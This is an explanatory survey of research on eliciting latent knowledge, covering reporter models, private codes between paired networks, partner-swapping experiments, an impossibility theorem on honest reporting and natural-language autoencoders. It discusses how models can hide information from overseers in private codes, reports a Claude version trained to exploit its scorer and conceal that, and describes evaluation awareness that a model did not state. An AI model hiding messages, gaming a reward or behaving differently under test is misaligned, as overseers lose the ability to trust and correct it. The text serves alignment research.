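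Supporters of the bottleneck reply that designers can penalise long answers, answers that do not look human, or the entropy of the answers (their average information). An entropy penalty discourages private codes that vary more than the truth does. Supporters accept that this penalty does not solve the general case.

Suppose the loss is the second model's prediction loss in bits plus λ times the entropy of the answers. Honestly reporting the hidden theft adds 0.47λ bits of penalty and removes 0.47 bits of prediction loss, so it lowers the total loss if λ is below 1. The same is true of a private signal about some other detail, provided the second model can use every bit of it. The penalty removes information that the second model doesn't need, but it doesn't favor useful honest information over useful private information. It also stays the same if two equally long answers exchange meanings,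 just as a limit on bits doesn't distinguish mass and charge from their sum and difference.

Several prize-winning proposals also restricted the reporter to a few possible answers, or required its answers to be consistent with one another. These rules make a private code harder to compute. The Alignment Research Center still has a counterexample. What people can see leaves many facts open, possibly including whether tampering has occurred, and a reporter could answer questions about them in whatever way best informs the second model. The center regards it as a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could find such a code, which may be too difficult in practice, so it gave these proposals prizes.

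Restricting the answers may also make the whole system's predictions less accurate, which matters if developers can choose an unrestricted system instead. The loss of accuracy could be small if a few high-level facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, are enough for good predictions.

### Limiting what the reporter reads

Other proposals restrict the reporter's input. A penalty on the number of internal variables the reporter reads might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator needs the predicted video, while the translator needs the intermediate results that led to it.

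A fixed selection of variables, like the one Poulsen Nautrup's filters make, may not work here, because a large predictor could store the same kind of fact in different places depending on what else it has detected. If the reporter can select variables case by case, it may sometimes need fewer of them to work out what a person would believe than to work out what is true, and in those cases the penalty favours the human simulator.

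Compressing the predictor's whole state into a short code has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center argues that if the code only has to support answers to a set of human questions, the shortest code may come from simulating a person and encoding the answers that person would consider possible. This code would be short because it discards everything that means nothing to people, but it would keep their mistakes. The center is unsure whether a network could compute such a code, and expects the best compression in practice to mix translation with imitation.

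### Changing partners

Hoagy Cunningham, one of the prize winners, looked for a way to make private codes fail. In *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* (2022), he argues that networks trained on human language share the ordinary meanings of words, but nothing leads them to the same private meanings. Information that a new partner can understand is therefore more likely to be in ordinary language. Cunningham concedes that two networks trained together for long enough will agree on a private code, so he proposes training each network to stay close to earlier versions of both.

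*Distilled Representations Research Agenda* (Cunningham, 2022) reports an autoencoder experiment conducted with Misha Wagner. Each input was a random string of 2N binary digits, which the encoder had to send to the decoder as only N numbers. For the first half of the string, the experimenters penalised departures from a preferred encoding in which each of the N numbers equals one digit. They set no preferred encoding for the second half.

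They first trained eight separate encoder–decoder pairs. The encoders followed the preferred encoding closely but also packed information about the second half into the same numbers. The experimenters then froze the decoders and trained new encoders from scratch, sending the messages for each batch of examples to a frozen decoder picked at random.

The new encoders quickly learned to communicate the first half. They mostly failed to communicate the second, because each decoder used a different code for it. The error on the second half was higher than with no information at all, which Cunningham found strange. This is possibly because the frozen decoders kept making confident guesses. If a digit is 0 or 1, always outputting ½ gives a squared error of 0.25, while confident guesses that are wrong half the time give an average of 0.5. This explanation fits his finding that the error was no longer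 worse than with no information when the decoders could retrain.

The method also worked when the experimenters applied the preferred encoding in fewer than 1 in 50 cases, so the networks extended it to the rest. But copying a digit is an easy rule to extend. Cunningham says a reporter would need a much harder kind of generalisation, and that several set-ups failed, including ones with encoders that were too weak. The networks also learned the preferred part so much faster than the rest of the encoding that stopping training early would have had the same effect.

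The experiment tests whether changing partners removes private information. Nothing in it corresponds to human error, so it does not test whether a reporter becomes a direct translator or a human simulator. If all the reporters imitate human belief, their mistaken answers will also make sense to every new partner. The Alignment Research Center raises this objection to training several reporters and requiring them to agree, a method that can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators.

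### Partners with the same private code

In *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Cunningham then looked for private codes in networks that identify birds from photographs. The first part of each network predicted features such as the wing pattern, and the second part used only these predictions to name the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a number predicting one feature can still carry other information.

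| Training | Species correct (%) | Species correct when human labels replace the predicted features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| both parts together | about 70 | about 15 |
| first part, then second part | about 40 | about 30 |

Training the parts together made the network much more accurate, but the second part then performed worse with the features people had recorded, because it had come to rely on extra information in the predictions.

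Cunningham expected separately trained networks to add this information in different ways. But when he connected the first part of one network to the second part of another, accuracy hardly changed. These networks had all started from the same pre-trained image model. Networks trained from scratch did not share a code in this way, but they were also much less accurate, so he does not conclude that pre-training alone explains the difference. The result is still a concern for language models, because agents built from the same base model may already have compatible private codes.

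Changing partners can also fail if the receiver recognises them. A small classifier could identify which of two networks had produced a set of predicted features with 82% to 98% accuracy, depending on the pair. A receiver that keeps learning could therefore learn a separate code for each sender. Freezing the decoders, as in the experiment with binary strings, prevents this.

### Partners with different goals

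In Cunningham's experiments with binary strings, every decoder had to rebuild the same input. Giving the receivers different tasks would put another kind of pressure on the code. For example, one receiver might need to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and another whether the camera is working. The reporter answers two yes-or-no questions, and each receiver is penalized for every answer it reads.

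| How the reporter answers | Answers the diamond receiver needs | Answers the camera receiver needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| each question honestly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| each question with the answer to the other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the diamond question honestly, the camera question by whether the two true answers match | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The penalty rules out the code that mixes the two facts but still allows the one that swaps them. When agents have different goals, a private code is penalized more if it spreads a fact over several answers, but not if it uses a consistent private vocabulary. Familiar words with the wrong meanings would mislead a person more than an unfamiliar code would.

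A new receiver that expects the usual meanings would misunderstand the swapped answers. Varied partners can therefore discourage private vocabularies, if the partners' own private codes differ, and varied goals can discourage mixtures. Neither discourages a human simulator unless some receiver's task depends on a fact that people would miss. All of this assumes that the reporter gains when the receivers do well. A reporter with conflicting goals could withhold facts, as a biased sender does.

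### What the impossibility theorem covers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honest answers. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. In symbols, answering that Y has the value y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

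where P is the probability the agent assigns and o is what it observes. An agent that knows enough about its surroundings is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers looks like a reasonable way to train for honesty.

The reward depends on what an evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for that reward in all circumstances gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, honest agents and agents that simulate the evaluator earn the same reward. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may then produce either. The theorem does not estimate how likely training is to produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

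A bottleneck is meant to give the direct translator and the human simulator different losses. It does so when a hidden theft affects what the second model has to predict, so the theorem does not rule out the approach. However, similar reasoning applies to private codes. Friedl and colleagues also prove a more general result about any two goals that reward the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. If an honest reporter and one with a private code are equally useful to the second model and fit the labels equally well, a method that depends only on the loss may produce either.

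They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and use words in the same way. This leaves out private meanings and what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, where a predictor's internal description of the world contains nothing that corresponds directly to "diamond".

### A present-day version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a pair of language models that closely resembles the most common auxiliary-AI proposal, since one model describes a hidden state in words and the other has to rebuild the state from that description. The feared private code did appear in some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries, where the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers think enough further optimisation would probably produce a private code even after that initial training, although they have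 not seen this happen.

They also tested whether the descriptions reveal what a model conceals, using a version of Claude trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide this. AI agents using the descriptions to investigate this model could find the cause of its behavior without access to its training data. However, the describing model began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have had the same knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that describing models often report their own knowledge, and that existing tests can be solved from the conversation alone.

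*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this second problem with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One task was to identify people's native language from essays they had written in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking about such attributes, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its hidden states than from the original text. The descriptions apparently contained information that the model did not report when asked directly.

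Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions became more common when they steered the model's internal activity towards this suspicion, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same changes would appear if the hidden state recorded only that a prompt looks artificial. The first model could write "suspects a test" for any prompt that looks artificial, and the second model could still rebuild the state from those words.
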